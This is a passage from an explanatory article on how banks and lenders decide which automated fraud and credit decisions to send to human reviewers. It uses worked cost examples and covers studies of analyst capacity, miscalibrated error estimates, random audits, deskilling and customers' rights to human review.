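| Six | Queue-aware | 1% | 22% |
| Three | Fixed | 77% | 32% |
| Three | Queue-aware | 12% | 31% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule was clearly better. With three, it lost its advantage because most of its alerts expired. A bank that halves its fraud team may therefore need a different referral rule. Shift patterns also mattered. When Zeimarani and colleagues spread the six analysts' hours evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, compared with 2% when the same hours were scheduled to follow the flow of payments.

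More review also meant more wrongful refusals. With six analysts and the fixed rule, there were 404 wrongful refusals in 20 days, 361 made by analysts and the rest by the automatic block. These results depend on Zeimarani and colleagues' assumptions that a review typically takes six minutes, and that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they see but only 55% of scams in which the victim was tricked into paying. If real analysts are that poor at spotting scams, referring more scams to them will achieve less than the fraud scores suggest.

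Reviewers have different strengths too. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed a system that estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert and assigns alerts without exceeding anyone's workload limit. In tests, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but the nine analysts in each test were simulated, so a real team might gain more or less.

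A bank can also use its reviewers' time more efficiently by asking them to approve rules instead of single payments. The large bank whose analysts approve an agent's fraud rules monitors more than 80 million signals a day. The Asian Banker reported that the agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and that fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year. Other changes may have contributed to that fall. Having analysts approve fraud rules is still consistent with the referral rule, because one bad fraud rule can block thousands of good payments, which easily justifies a £30 review.

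### When the error estimates are wrong

The referral rule depends on the tool's true chance of error, which may be far from the tool's own estimate. Suppose the tool reports a 5% chance of error for 10,000 cases in which it is really wrong 15% of the time. The lender leaves them all to the tool, at an average cost of £300 each instead of the £190 each that referral would have cost. This costs the lender an extra £1.1 million, with no sign that the rule has failed.

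*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of output. A lender could use different thresholds for recommended approvals and recommended refusals. A very poor score can do more harm than having no tool. When Zeimarani and colleagues added a lot of random noise to their fraud scores, the fixed rule wrongly blocked about 423,000 transfers because so many reached the maximum score. The estimated harm was several times the value of the fraud.

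Lenders can correct the estimates by checking them against results, but they often learn whether the tool was right only in the cases they refer. If the tool is wrong in 15% of cases of a certain kind, there is a 52% chance that reviewers will find no mistakes in the first four. A lender that then estimates the error rate at zero will stop referring such cases and never discover its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with the evidence so far, so referrals continue until there are enough reviews to justify stopping. Their method assumes that the experts are always right, and they tested it on mathematics and medical questions, so a lender would have to adapt it.

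Random audits of the automated cases are another solution. In a framework by Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, a bank may automate a group of cases only while recent random audits show that the error rate is within its limit. Everything else stays with reviewers. Deng tested this on three sets of transactions with simulated audits:

| Dataset | Cases automated | Cases that reviewers had to check |
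|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84% | 24% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67% | 46% |
| Elliptic++ (cryptocurrency) | 81% | 43% |

Each row adds up to more than 100% because reviewers also audited some of the automated cases. On the cryptocurrency data, these audits made up more than half of the reviewers' work. A bank that budgets only for the 19% of cases it hasn't automated would therefore have less than half the staff it needs. Deng found that sparse audits delayed automation, so auditing less isn't a simple solution. These results also depend on the tool's error rate not having changed since the audits. A bank that allowed for change could automate fewer cases.

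### When the bank and the customer lose different amounts

The simple rule gives every mistake the same cost. For the nurse's bank, a wrongly approved loan costs £9,400 and a wrongly refused one costs £600 in lost profit. Suppose the bank refers 100 applications that the tool wants to refuse, of which 20 would be repaid and 80 would default. The reviewers approve 15 of the 20 good applications, but also four of the 80 bad ones. They make nine mistakes, while the tool would have made 20.

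The reviews nevertheless leave the bank worse off. Without review, the tool's 20 wrongful refusals would have cost it £12,000. The reviewers' five wrongful refusals cost £3,000, their four bad loans cost £37,600 and the reviews themselves cost £3,000, for a total of £43,600. A bank that considers only its own profit would therefore stop referring these refusals, even though the referrals gave 15 more people loans they could repay.

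The answer can change if the bank counts customers' losses. An applicant the bank wrongly refuses may have to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate or turn down a job that needs a car. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant more than about £2,100, the benefit to the 15 people outweighs the bank's extra cost, leaving aside any harm to the four who default. These losses seldom appear in a bank's accounts, so managers have to estimate them and decide explicitly how much weight to give them.

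### Skill and rights

Reviewers may get worse at their work if the tool makes nearly all the decisions, because they see fewer of the ordinary applications that teach new underwriters to recognise unusual ones. If the reviewers' error rate on the 12,000 referred cases rose from 8% to 15%, the gain from reviewing them would fall from £3.72 million to £2.04 million. The lender could give its reviewers 2,000 ordinary cases a year to decide for practice, without showing them the tool's output or acting on their decisions. At £30 each, these cases would cost £60,000, which is worthwhile if the practice prevents a small part of that fall. The practice would also keep staff ready to take over if the lender had to switch the tool off.

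Some methods train a model to do well only on the cases it will decide itself, leaving the hard ones to human reviewers. Alves and colleagues advise against this because the model would do badly on those hard cases if it had to decide them when no reviewers were available.

When a customer with a right to human review asks for one, the lender must provide it, whatever it costs and however unlikely the tool is to be wrong. Where the tool is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers in 3%, each such review costs the lender an average of £70, so 5,000 requests a year would cost £350,000. The lender should set aside staff for these requests before it applies the referral rule to other decisions.

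Without such rights, the rule would disadvantage people who borrow small amounts. Suppose a bank in the EU refuses a €500 loan on which it would have earned €20. A €30 review would cost more than the bank could earn from the loan, but the applicant has the same right to a human assessment as someone who asked for €15,000.
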